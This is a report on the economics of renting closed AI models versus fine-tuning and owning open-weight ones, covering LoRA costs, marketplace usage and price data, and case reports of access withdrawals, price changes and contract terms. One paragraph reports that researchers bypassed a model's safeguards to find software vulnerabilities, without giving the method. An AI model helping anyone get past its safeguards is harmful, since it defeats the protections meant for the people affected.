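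If a model has 32 layers with four such matrices in each, the adapter has about 8.4 million weights. At two bytes per weight, it takes 17 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for a full copy of an eight-billion-weight model. A bookkeeping practice could keep one adapter for restaurant accounts and another for builders' accounts, and use both with the same model. It could also add an adapter permanently to the original weights so that the adapter wouldn't slow the model down.

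Hu and colleagues found that LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning, or better, on the models they tested, while training up to 10,000 times fewer weights. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples but falls behind when there is more to learn than the adapter can hold. A small firm with a few hundred contracts is unlikely to reach that limit.

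### Small tuned models against large general ones

The broadest comparison is *LoRA Land* (2024), in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ten small open-weight models on each of 31 tasks, making 310 tuned models. These beat the untuned versions by 34 points on average and GPT-4, then a leading closed model, by 10. GPT-4 still did better on some broader tasks, such as writing Python code. Most of the researchers worked for Predibase, a company that sold fine-tuning. The tuned models had also trained on examples of each task, while GPT-4 was given only instructions. The comparison fits a firm choosing between tuning a small model and prompting a large one, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 would have done with the same training.

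*Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (Marquez Ayala et al., 2025), a smaller and more recent study, tested models on a single business task, turning a written request into an automated workflow in a strict format that other software could read. Fine-tuning a small model gave results about 10% better on average than prompting large ones, including GPT-4o. The researchers worked at ServiceNow, which sells workflow software and so already had relevant examples, whereas a small firm would often have to create its own.

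Both studies used general models that are now well out of date, and a newer model can quickly overtake a specialised one. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra medical training, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam in 2023. Later that year, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got 90.2% from GPT-4 without any medical fine-tuning, by improving the prompts and having the model answer each question several times. Med-PaLM 2 was a large model, so this comparison didn't test small specialised ones.

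Whether fine-tuning pays therefore depends on how much work the firm can do before a general model catches up. Suppose a law office spends six minutes labelling each of 500 contracts. With staff time at $60 an hour, this costs $3,000. The tuned model gets 5% of contracts wrong. The general model's error rate starts at 10% and halves every year, so it matches the tuned model after 12 months. If the office handles 1,000 contracts a month and each mistake costs $10, the tuned model will have prevented about 265 mistakes by then and saved about $2,700, slightly less than the labelling cost. With 2,000 contracts a month, it would have saved about $5,300.

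But the office still has its 500 labelled contracts, and it can use them to tune a newer small model for little more than the cost of computing and testing. Small models are also improving quickly. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen3.8 27B beat Qwen3.7-Plus, which Willison describes as one of the company's strongest models of any size only three months earlier. An owner that retunes with each good release may keep its lead on a narrow task for years, especially if the right answer depends on the firm's own rules. The lead will disappear sooner if a general model can follow those rules from a prompt.

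The labelled contracts are also useful before any training. If the office sets 100 aside and tests several models on them, it will learn more about V_c − V_o for its own work than it could from any public index.

### Who keeps the tuned model

In 2025, OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens to fine-tune its closed model GPT-4.1, $5 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and $1.50 for GPT-4.1 nano. Using a tuned GPT-4.1 cost 50% more per token than using the standard one. Google let customers tune some of its Gemini models through its cloud, and Amazon did the same for Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Suppliers choose which models customers can tune and can withdraw the service, so a firm buying in late 2026 needs to check that the model it wants is available.

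The law office's 500 contracts, with short answers, come to about 2.2 million tokens. At those prices, training GPT-4.1 on them for three passes would cost $165, compared with $3,000 for labelling. Tuning a very small model on a suitable card the office already owned would use at most a few cents' worth of electricity. The price of training is therefore a weak reason to choose one route over the other.

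Control over the result is a stronger reason to tune an open model. A tuned closed model stays with the supplier, and the customer usually loses it when the supplier retires the original. In January 2024, OpenAI shut down its first GPT-3 models, and the versions customers had fine-tuned stopped working too. Customers had six months' notice. To continue, they could reuse their examples, but they had to train a newer model and check that it worked as well as the old one.

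A firm that tunes an open-weight model can keep both the adapter and the underlying model's weights, and run them for as long as it has a suitable machine. It can also move them to any host that accepts adapters. The firm is responsible for testing the result, including checking whether tuning has weakened the model's safeguards. An adapter works only with the model it was made for, so the firm has to train a new one to move to a better model, just as OpenAI's customers did. But the firm can choose when to switch, and can keep the old version running until it is satisfied with the new one.

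## Market data: what buyers pay and where the revenue goes

In 2025, most people who paid for AI models through an open marketplace chose closed ones, although open-weight models cost far less. In 2026, open-weight models took over most of the traffic on at least one large open marketplace, but closed models still accounted for most of the revenue.

### Closed models' lead in 2025

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) collected daily prices and usage from the OpenRouter marketplace between May and September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and brought in over 95% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models earned $2.70 million through the platform, while models from DeepSeek, the top open-weight earner, brought in $76,000.

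The difference in quality looks too small to explain why open-weight models are used less than closed ones. They scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science. Among models with similar prices and benchmark scores, open-weight models processed 63% to 88% fewer tokens than closed ones. This is only a correlation, and it is not statistically significant in some versions of the calculation.

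Writers quote the price gap from this study as sixfold, 84% or 87%, but these figures come from two measures. Across the whole period, the average price of open-weight models, weighted by use, was 15.66% of the average for closed models. Open-weight models were therefore 84% cheaper, and closed models cost a little over six times as much. For the summer alone, the averages were $0.23 and $1.86 per million tokens, a gap of 87%, which MIT Sloan quotes for general readers. Taboga puts "six times" next to the summer prices, which differ by a factor of about eight.

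Both measures compare what buyers paid, so the gap could partly reflect buyers of closed models choosing more powerful models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and co-authors, controls for this by comparing models with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. Open-weight models were still 85% to 91% cheaper, depending on what else the calculation held constant. The 2026 version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* gives about 90%. All these figures cover input tokens only, so they miss the extra cost of a model that writes longer answers.

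### From one platform to $24.8 billion

Nagle and Yue then estimated how much buyers could save by switching. They call a closed model "dominated" if, in the same week, some open-weight model both scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, cost $2.00 per million input tokens and got 67% on the science test, while Alibaba's Qwen 235B cost $0.18 and got 75%. For each dominated model, the saving is

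tokens used × (closed price − open-weight price)

They repeated the calculation for four benchmarks and three choices of replacement: the best performer, the cheapest model, and the best value. On average, 92% of closed models were dominated, and these handled 79% of closed-model tokens. Switching would have cut spending by 57.4% to 80.0%, with a median of 70.6%.

The rule is easy to satisfy because one benchmark is enough for a closed model to count as dominated, even if it wins on the other three. The coding benchmark also uses competition puzzles, whereas many customers want a model that can repair a large existing program, so a developer who paid for Claude Sonnet 4 to do that work may have had a good reason.

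OpenRouter's revenue was running at only $182 million a year, so Nagle and Yue scaled the saving up to the whole market in three ways.

| Basis for the size of the 2025 market | Market | Saving at 57.4% | Saving at 70.6% | Saving at 80.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm | $35.1 billion | $20.1 billion | **$24.8 billion** | $28.1 billion |
| Google's published token count | $42.7 billion | $24.5 billion | $30.2 billion | $34.2 billion |
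| Estimate of OpenAI's API revenue | $60.4 billion | $34.7 billion | $42.6 billion | $48.3 billion |

The bottom row is the least believable because it assumes OpenAI has the same share of OpenRouter as of the whole market, but many of OpenAI's customers buy from it directly. The calculation puts OpenAI's API revenue at no more than $2.4 billion a year, which would be 4% of a $60.4 billion market.

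The preferred estimate of the saving, $24.8 billion, depends on an assumption about growth. Nagle and Yue read the survey as showing spending of $3.5 billion in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025, and they assumed exponential growth to get $26.7 billion for the second half. Their appendix shows that straight-line growth would make the year's market $21.2 billion, which cuts the saving to about $15 billion. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* treats the same two numbers as levels of spending in early and mid-2025, which sounds more like annual rates. On that reading, exponential growth gives a market of about $9.5 billion and a saving of $6.7 billion.

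Nagle and Yue also point out that some buyers could save by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. They estimate that people already using open-weight models were saving $350 million to $1.23 billion a year compared with the cheapest equivalent closed models.

Buyers may have good reasons to forgo the saving, such as switching costs, a wish for a supplier they can hold liable, or a preference for qualities that benchmarks miss. Nagle and Yue also met organisations that wrongly believed an open-weight model would expose their data to competitors. Better information could correct that belief, but it wouldn't remove the other obstacles.

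### How strongly buyers respond to price

Buyers don't all switch to the cheapest host, even when several hosts offer the same open-weight model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* tracked prices and usage across hosts of the same model and estimated a price elasticity of −1.11, meaning that a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 1.11%. At that elasticity, a host that cut its price from $1.00 to $0.90 would sell about 12% more tokens, but its revenue would rise by only 1%.

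That is a weak response for a nearly identical product. The margin of error includes an elasticity of −1, and OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many users, so the figure doesn't purely measure customers' choices. But prices for the same model differed widely between hosts, partly because some were faster. Hosts therefore seem to have a little pricing power even though they don't control the weights.

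Some users of hosted models also can't switch hosts on the platform without changing models. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models had at least ten hosts, but 137 had only one. A firm that wants the option to switch should check how many hosts offer its model, since a permissive licence doesn't guarantee that a second company will host it.

Firms also tended to rely mainly on one model. Using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, Demirer and co-authors found that slightly more than half of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2025. Most of the others sent over 90% of their tokens to one model, which looks more like experimenting with other models than dividing work among them. Azure offered mainly OpenAI's closed models at the time, so these records can't show how readily firms would switch to open-weight models. They suggest, however, that many firms had no tested alternative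 ready if their supplier changed its terms.

### The shift in 2026

OpenRouter's traffic changed quickly in the first half of 2026. Taboga tracked the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four leading American developers.

| Week beginning | All tokens | Tokens on the four developers' closed models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
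| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The remaining 77% includes closed models from smaller developers as well as open-weight models. The four developers' traffic nearly tripled in the six months when their share fell sharply. They lost share because other models grew much faster, and there is little sign that many of their customers left.

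The web-hosting company Vercel runs a similar service, AI Gateway, used mainly by software developers. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June, and Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reported the August figures and put the open-weight share in December 2025 at less than 10%. If open-weight models have a share q of tokens and s of spending, the average closed token costs

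[(1 − s)/(1 − q)] ÷ [s/q]

times as much as the average open-weight token. This gives the last column below.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of a closed token relative to an open-weight one |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Under 4% | Over 9.8 times |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |

By October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) was reporting an open-weight share above 70% of tokens.

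To get the savings Nagle and Yue described, buyers would have to move existing work off closed models, and this growth doesn't mean they have. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, most of the model's traffic on the gateway was new. Total spending there rose 37% that month, so the four largest closed developers earned at least a fifth more than in June, even though their share of spending fell to 89%.

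Vercel's customers seem readier to switch than the Azure firms were a year earlier. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five moved at least a quarter of their usage between models. Connecting to a new model takes one line of code, so Vercel says that nothing locks a customer in, but a firm still has to test whether the new model does its work properly.

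### Why tokens and revenue diverge

Buyers use cheap models for bulk work and expensive ones where quality matters more. Suppose a firm sends 90 million tokens to an open-weight model at $0.20 per million and 10 million to a closed one at $10 per million. The open-weight model handles 90% of the tokens but accounts for $18 of the $118 bill, or 15%.

In Vercel's July figures, DeepSeek's V4 Flash handled nearly a fifth of all tokens at a sixteenth of the average price. Anthropic handled 30% of tokens but collected 65% of the spending, because its tokens cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the volume, while Anthropic collected more than 80% of the spending.

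Some open-weight models are expensive. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and they accounted for all of the increase in open-weight spending in July. A developer that publishes its weights can evidently charge a high price for a while, at least when few other companies can run such a large model.

The spread of agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, also inflates token counts. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), agents sent 79% of the platform's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% a year earlier. An agent that reads a 10,000-token file 50 times uses half a million input tokens, even if it changes only one line. A large share of tokens is therefore weak evidence of a large share of useful work. Spending is a better guide to what buyers value, but it understates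 the benefit of a cheap model that works well.

### What routed traffic misses

OpenRouter and Vercel have data only on requests that pass through their own systems. Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter had about 1% of the market or less in 2025. Azure's AI service alone handled 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter handled all year.

The missing traffic could bias the results either way. Large companies often contract directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, and office workers use chatbot subscriptions, so routed traffic understates closed models' share. It also misses open models that people run on their own machines or access directly through a host. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* repeats a claim by one host, Together AI, that its traffic grew from about 30 billion tokens a month to more than 400 trillion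 in nine months. Vercel counts only four open-weight developers, all of them Chinese, and values every request at the developer's list price, ignoring discounts.

In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise", although he maintains a public collection of them.

Spending records from ordinary businesses look very different from the gateway data. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that only 3.6% of American businesses on Ramp, a platform for managing company spending, use open-source or Chinese models. Vercel's 56% is a share of tokens rather than businesses, and a few software companies can generate an enormous number of tokens, so both figures can be right. Ramp's records would also miss free downloads and open-weight models inside applications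 that firms buy. Still, the 3.6% is probably the better guide to what a typical small firm does now.

Those businesses still paid less per token. The average price on Ramp fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 by September. Suppliers cut prices and customers moved to cheaper closed models. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, making it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. Vercel's average price fell 13.6% in July. It fell another 23.2% in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026), for a total drop of 34% over the two months.

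The price cuts fit the theory that an open-weight alternative protects customers who never use it, but competition between closed suppliers or lower running costs could also have caused the cuts. Roytburg quotes Ramp's chief economist as saying that Anthropic, whose average price was nearly double OpenAI's, probably has some pricing power but that this power is "wearing down".

### Share prices after two Chinese releases

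Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so they also show who investors think will gain or lose from open-weight models. Taboga compared share prices in the days around the releases of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index of large US companies | −1.5% | −1.5% |
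| Nvidia, which designs AI processors | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM 5.2 | No data | −35.1% |

DeepSeek had reported very low training costs and charged far less than its closed rivals. Investors seem to have concluded that AI would need fewer processors, so Nvidia's shares fell most. Kimi K3 wasn't especially cheap, and the largest share price losses in July were among other Chinese developers selling similar models. Alibaba also publishes open-weight models, but its shares barely moved, perhaps because it can sell cloud services and many other products alongside them.

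Taboga argues from this that open weights move profits between layers of the industry rather than eliminate them. As in Teece's account of complementary assets, the money goes to whoever controls the other things customers need, such as computing capacity, applications or a trusted contract. Moonshot, for example, had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the capacity to serve everyone who wanted one.

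The share prices are weak support for such a broad claim. Companies were reporting their earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing semiconductor shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga did not adjust for any of this. He also had to choose the dates partly by judgement, because the market reacted to DeepSeek only several days after the release. Share prices also can't show how a supplier's lost profit is split between customers and other suppliers.

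Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so cheap models hadn't reduced demand for its processors. Taboga sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. Demirer and co-authors concluded the opposite for the short run, because demand must respond less to lower prices across the whole market than to the price differences between hosts that they measured. They accept that the response could be stronger over several years, as firms find new uses for AI. Nvidia's growth fits that, but it also reflects a rush to build data centres that might have happened without DeepSeek.

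### Whether investors are subsidising renters

Low prices may not last if suppliers are losing money. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April was eight times OpenAI's, so at present far more money goes to the leading supplier of processors than to the best-known supplier of models.

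OpenAI's costs include research on future models and computing for people who use ChatGPT free, so a bookkeeping practice that pays OpenAI $600 a month does not necessarily receive $1,254 worth of service. Whether the practice is subsidised depends on which of OpenAI's costs its fee should cover.

API customers probably pay more than it costs to run the models they use. Hosts of open-weight models have to cover their running costs from what they charge, and customers pay roughly six to ten times as much per token for closed models. Nagle and Yue argue that differences in running costs can't explain so large a gap. The evidence is indirect because closed developers don't publish their models' sizes and some hosts may be selling at a loss. The price of a supplier's cheapest models, such as Luna after its 80% price cut, could be much closer to cost, as could the price of a flat subscription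 for someone who uses it all day.

If the fee is meant to cover a share of research as well, OpenAI's investors are subsidising its customers as a group. The company would have needed to double its revenue to break even on the same costs. It could raise revenue by finding more customers or charging existing ones more. It could also spend less on research, which would slow the improvement of its models but not make the current ones more expensive to use.

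Users of open-weight models also benefit from others' spending, since they pay nothing towards training. Roytburg describes a price war among Chinese developers, and Taboga notes that Chinese governments support the industry with investment funds and computing vouchers. This doesn't prove that any particular price is subsidised. If the support ends, firms that downloaded the weights will still have them, while renters will keep only the money they saved when prices were low.

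Suppliers may also change what they charge for. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in September 2026 that she would like to stop counting tokens and have business customers pay only for completed work. Customers would then not pay for failed attempts. But OpenAI could more easily base its fee for a completed contract review on what the review is worth to a law office, so it could keep more of the gain even as the cost of producing tokens falls.

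## Case reports: changes of price, terms and access

A firm that rents a model at a good price can lose that price, or access to the model, at short notice. Several events since 2025 show how much warning customers got and what they could do about it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its most advanced model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

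Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the US government's order to suspend access arrived, and the script received an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic apologised to customers but gave no date for the model's return, because that depended on the government.

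The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested several weaker models, which found the same vulnerabilities. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Access returned on 1 July, after 12 lost working days, but Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before, and those requests went to Opus 4.8 instead.

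A writer at ServeTheHome, a website about computer servers, had a software project "stopped in its tracks" because the older models were much less accurate on it. Customers had only had Fable 5 for three days, though, so few could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A law office that used AI to find payment dates probably lost very little. It would have lost much more if the order had covered a model it had relied on for a year.

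Large companies that already used several suppliers were better placed. CKEditor's *LLM Model Fallback Is a Product Strategy* cites a Reuters report that Siemens, Renault, Orange and ChapsVision mix American, Chinese and European models. Siemens runs DeepSeek, Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron, among others. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that the episode led many more American businesses to discuss open models.

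Customers still can't tell which models a future order might affect. The US government has set up a framework for reviewing advanced models but hadn't published it by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

### A subscription change that Anthropic reversed

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced that subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it until 7 July. After that, they would have to buy credits on top of their subscriptions to use it. They had one week's notice of this change. After complaints, Anthropic extended the deadline to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

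The company then dropped much of the plan. From 20 July, the more expensive Max and Team Premium subscriptions included Fable 5, again for up to half of the allowance. Subscribers on the cheaper Pro and Team Standard plans still had to buy credits, though they received $100 worth free. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the reversal mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps to a lesser extent from Kimi K3. Anthropic had originally worried about running short of computing capacity.

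Willison's explanation is an inference, but it fits the theory of the price ceiling. People paying $100 or $200 a month could easily switch to a rival that included its best model. Subscribers on the cheaper plans did worse, much like the low-value users in the theory of price menus. Their free credit was still worth having for light use. At Fable 5's API prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, $100 would pay for about 1,700 short contract reviews, or fewer if the model reasoned at length before answering.

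Anthropic's consumer terms let it change the service without notice, so it can remove the model people were paying for while keeping the subscription price the same.

### A customer with a rival owner, and a retired model

Windsurf, a start-up that sold a programming assistant, lost most of its direct access to Claude models in early June 2025. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Windsurf looked for capacity at other companies that hosted Claude, withdrew the models from its free plan and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. Paying users could connect their own Anthropic accounts. Windsurf regained direct access after another company, Cognition, bought it in July.

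Windsurf's customers had done nothing to provoke Anthropic, and many had no contract with it. A small firm that buys an application can lose access to the underlying model because of a dispute between two other companies. Suppliers may also start selling products that compete with their customers' own. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), a manager at the software firm SmartBear gives the risk of such competition as one reason to consider open-weight models.

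More commonly, users lose a model because its provider retires it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users preferred the older model and complained, so OpenAI restored it to paying subscribers within days. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, though some organisations could keep using it in custom assistants until 3 April. According to StudioMeyer, a company blog, this affected roughly 800,000 people a week.

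Most ChatGPT users of GPT-4o had about two weeks' notice of its retirement, whereas API customers had six months to replace their fine-tuned GPT-3 models. ChatGPT users could choose another model from a menu, but a worker who had spent months refining instructions for GPT-4o also had to check whether those instructions still worked.

### Events that hit users of open-weight models

Users of open-weight models have also faced higher prices and limited access. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August 2026, the first rise in the list price of an open model. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek had overtaken Google as the most requested developer on OpenRouter. It may have raised prices because of its popularity, though the timing alone doesn't prove this.

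The increase would have mattered to firms that had switched to save money. Taboga cites a July report that Lindy, a start-up, had moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Such a firm could look for another host or stay with DeepSeek, which was still cheap. Even if the whole price of DeepSeek's V4 Flash model had risen 4.6 times, a token would have cost less than a third of the July average on Vercel's gateway.

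When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it scheduled the weights for later publication. A few days after the release, it paused new subscriptions because it was short of capacity. Until it published the weights, the people it turned away couldn't run the model on another host.

A government can restrict future open-weight models too. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, and doesn't cover access through websites, apps or APIs. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of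 Chinese AI* (October 2026). The draft therefore doesn't affect existing copies, but it could delay or prevent the release of new models. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this could affect users everywhere.

Governments can also restrict which AI products public bodies use. Australia banned DeepSeek products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. A public body subject to such a rule may have to stop using a model even if it has its own working copy.

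Two important intermediaries changed hands in 2026. Stripe, a payments company, bought OpenRouter in August for $7.5 billion. Nvidia bought Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models, in September for nearly $13 billion. Gillin quotes an analyst who says that most companies' practical path to an open-weight model "runs through that hub". Neither purchase has demonstrably harmed users, but Nvidia now owns the main site for downloading models and is the main supplier of the processors that run them. It benefits when people run open-weight models, so it has a reason to keep the downloads free, but also a reason to make the models work best on its own hardware.

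The next table separates what a firm with its own copy keeps in each of these situations from what it still needs from others.

| Event | What the firm keeps | What it still needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| The developer raises its API price | The published version, at the cost of running it | A competing host, if the firm can't run the model |
| The developer runs out of capacity | Any version it has already downloaded | Hardware or hosting for a large model |
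| A government restricts exports | Models that developers have already published | Permission for the next release |
| A new owner changes a download site | Files on its own disks | Another place to get new models and updates |
| Someone finds a security flaw | A copy that nobody can change remotely | A correction, and someone to install it |

Renting has its clearest advantage in security fixes. Anthropic trained its new filter in under three weeks and applied it to every Fable 5 user at once. Anyone running an open-weight model has to install fixes themselves, but can refuse one that blocks legitimate work. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models, and 22% named a lack of specialised support.

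### What the contracts allow

Suppliers' standard terms offer little protection against such changes. Anthropic's commercial terms require 30 days' notice of new rates but don't limit the increase. Thirty days would be enough for a customer to change suppliers if it had already tested a replacement, but probably not if it had to start from nothing.

A new model can also come with new conditions. Fable 5 customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. The writer at ServeTheHome was therefore careful about what to send the model. A law office that had promised clients that no supplier would store their documents might have been unable to use it at all.

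Suppliers also commonly forbid customers from using a model's output to train a competing model. This could raise the cost of moving from renting to owning. In the earlier example, a law office spent $3,000 on staff time to label 500 contracts for fine-tuning. Fable 5 could draft the same labels for about $30, and staff could check a sample. If the ban covered this use, the office would have to label the contracts by hand or find an open-weight model whose licence allowed this use. Whether the ban applies depends on how the supplier's terms define competition, though a small model that reads contracts for one office hardly competes with Claude.

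The ban's main targets are other AI developers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract about 16 million exchanges from Claude. Taboga describes the claims as contested and notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3. If the accusation is true, users of these developers' open-weight models have benefited from breaches of Anthropic's terms, and stricter enforcement could slow later releases.

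Suppliers may also keep what they learn from a customer's use. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, explains how several ordinary clauses together allow this. The supplier sells access to a service, so using it gives the customer no stake in the model. The supplier defines the customer's property as only the output it receives, and reserves all other rights, including rights to improvements, for itself. Business customers can often negotiate the price but rarely get these clauses changed.

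The essay illustrates the problem with a hypothetical bank that licenses a fraud-detection system. The bank supplies transaction records, labels and corrections that improve the system, but the contract assigns all improvements to the supplier. When the bank leaves, it loses the improved system, and the supplier sells what it has learned to the bank's competitors. The example reflects contracts that the essay's author has seen in financial services.

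The effect on a small firm could be large. The bookkeeping practice's labelled restaurant accounts let it do the work for $120 per client, while its rivals needed $140. If a supplier could use those records to improve the model for every practice in town, the rivals' costs would also fall to $120. Competition would then push the price down, and restaurants would get the $20 that the practice used to keep. If the practice tuned an open-weight model on its own machine, it could keep both the records and the tuned weights to itself.

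But the essay overgeneralises when it treats every customer interaction as something the supplier learns from. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training on customers' content, so the bookkeeping practice would face much less risk as an Anthropic API customer. The risk is greater with a specialist supplier that tunes its product on customers' records, or with a personal chatbot account whose owner hasn't opted out of training.

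The essay asks courts to examine these clauses more closely when customers couldn't see or value what they were giving up, but it doesn't propose banning them. It argues that suppliers are using contracts to get exclusive control over methods and systems, which US copyright law deliberately leaves free for others to use. The main objection is that businesses should be free to agree to such terms in return for a better service. American courts have disagreed about similar contracts, so a small firm would be unwise to rely on winning such a case. One federal appeals court enforced limits on using a database that copyright didn't protect, while another refused to enforce restrictions on copying functional parts of software.

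### How often these things happen

One confirmed shutdown proves that a government can take a commercial model away overnight, but it is weak evidence of how often this will happen. Companies have sold access to large language models for about six years, and Digital Applied (2026), an agency's guide to switching models, describes June's shutdown as the first publicly confirmed case of its kind. If such shutdowns occur at random and at a steady rate, one in six years gives a 95% interval for the average rate from one every 240 years to nearly one a year. The rate may well have changed now that the US government reviews advanced models.

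News coverage is also a poor basis for comparing renting with owning. Journalists report when a supplier withdraws a famous model, but rarely when a small firm loses a week to a broken server. Many accounts of how customers coped come from companies that sell software or advice for switching, and these companies have a reason to exaggerate the danger. For example, CKEditor claims that flexible organisations recovered fastest after the Fable shutdown, but the companies it names said only that they used several suppliers.

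Model retirements and price changes are much easier to predict than interference by a government or rival. GPT-4o lasted 21 months in ChatGPT, and suppliers of closed models regularly replace them. A firm that rents should expect to switch models at some point even without such interference.

### Preparing to leave

The most useful preparation is for the firm to test a second model on its own work. OM Concepts, a small business blog, suggests running twenty real cases through the second model with the same tools and standards. The firm records how often the model retries, how often staff correct it and how much each acceptable result costs. At 15 minutes of staff time per case and $60 an hour, the test would cost about $300, plus a few dollars for tokens.

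Whether testing a second model in advance is worthwhile depends on how often the firm has to switch. Suppose AI is worth $5,000 a month to a bookkeeping practice, or about $227 per working day, and the practice's second-choice model provides 80% of that. If an advance test gets the second model working five days sooner, it saves about $900. An annual $300 test would therefore pay for itself if the practice had to switch at least once every three years. Shutdowns alone might be too rare to justify the test, but retirements, price rises and subscription changes can also force a switch.

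The main preparations vary widely in cost. These estimates reuse prices from the cost calculations and assume that staff already know how to set up the software.

| Preparation | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Keep instructions, documents and labelled examples in the firm's own files | A few hours of staff time |
| Test twenty cases on a second model each year | $300 |
| Open an account with a second supplier or host | Usually little or nothing until the firm uses it |
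| Save a compressed copy of Qwen3.8 27B | 17 gigabytes of disk space |
| Rent a cloud processor for 12 working days during an outage | About $65 |
| Keep a $30,000 machine ready for three years | $833 a month |

Digital Applied also recommends a router, software that sends requests to another model when the usual one fails. A router can turn a sudden shutdown into a small interruption, but if another company runs it, the firm using it depends on one more supplier. The firm also needs to test the second model beforehand, or that model may quickly produce many bad answers.

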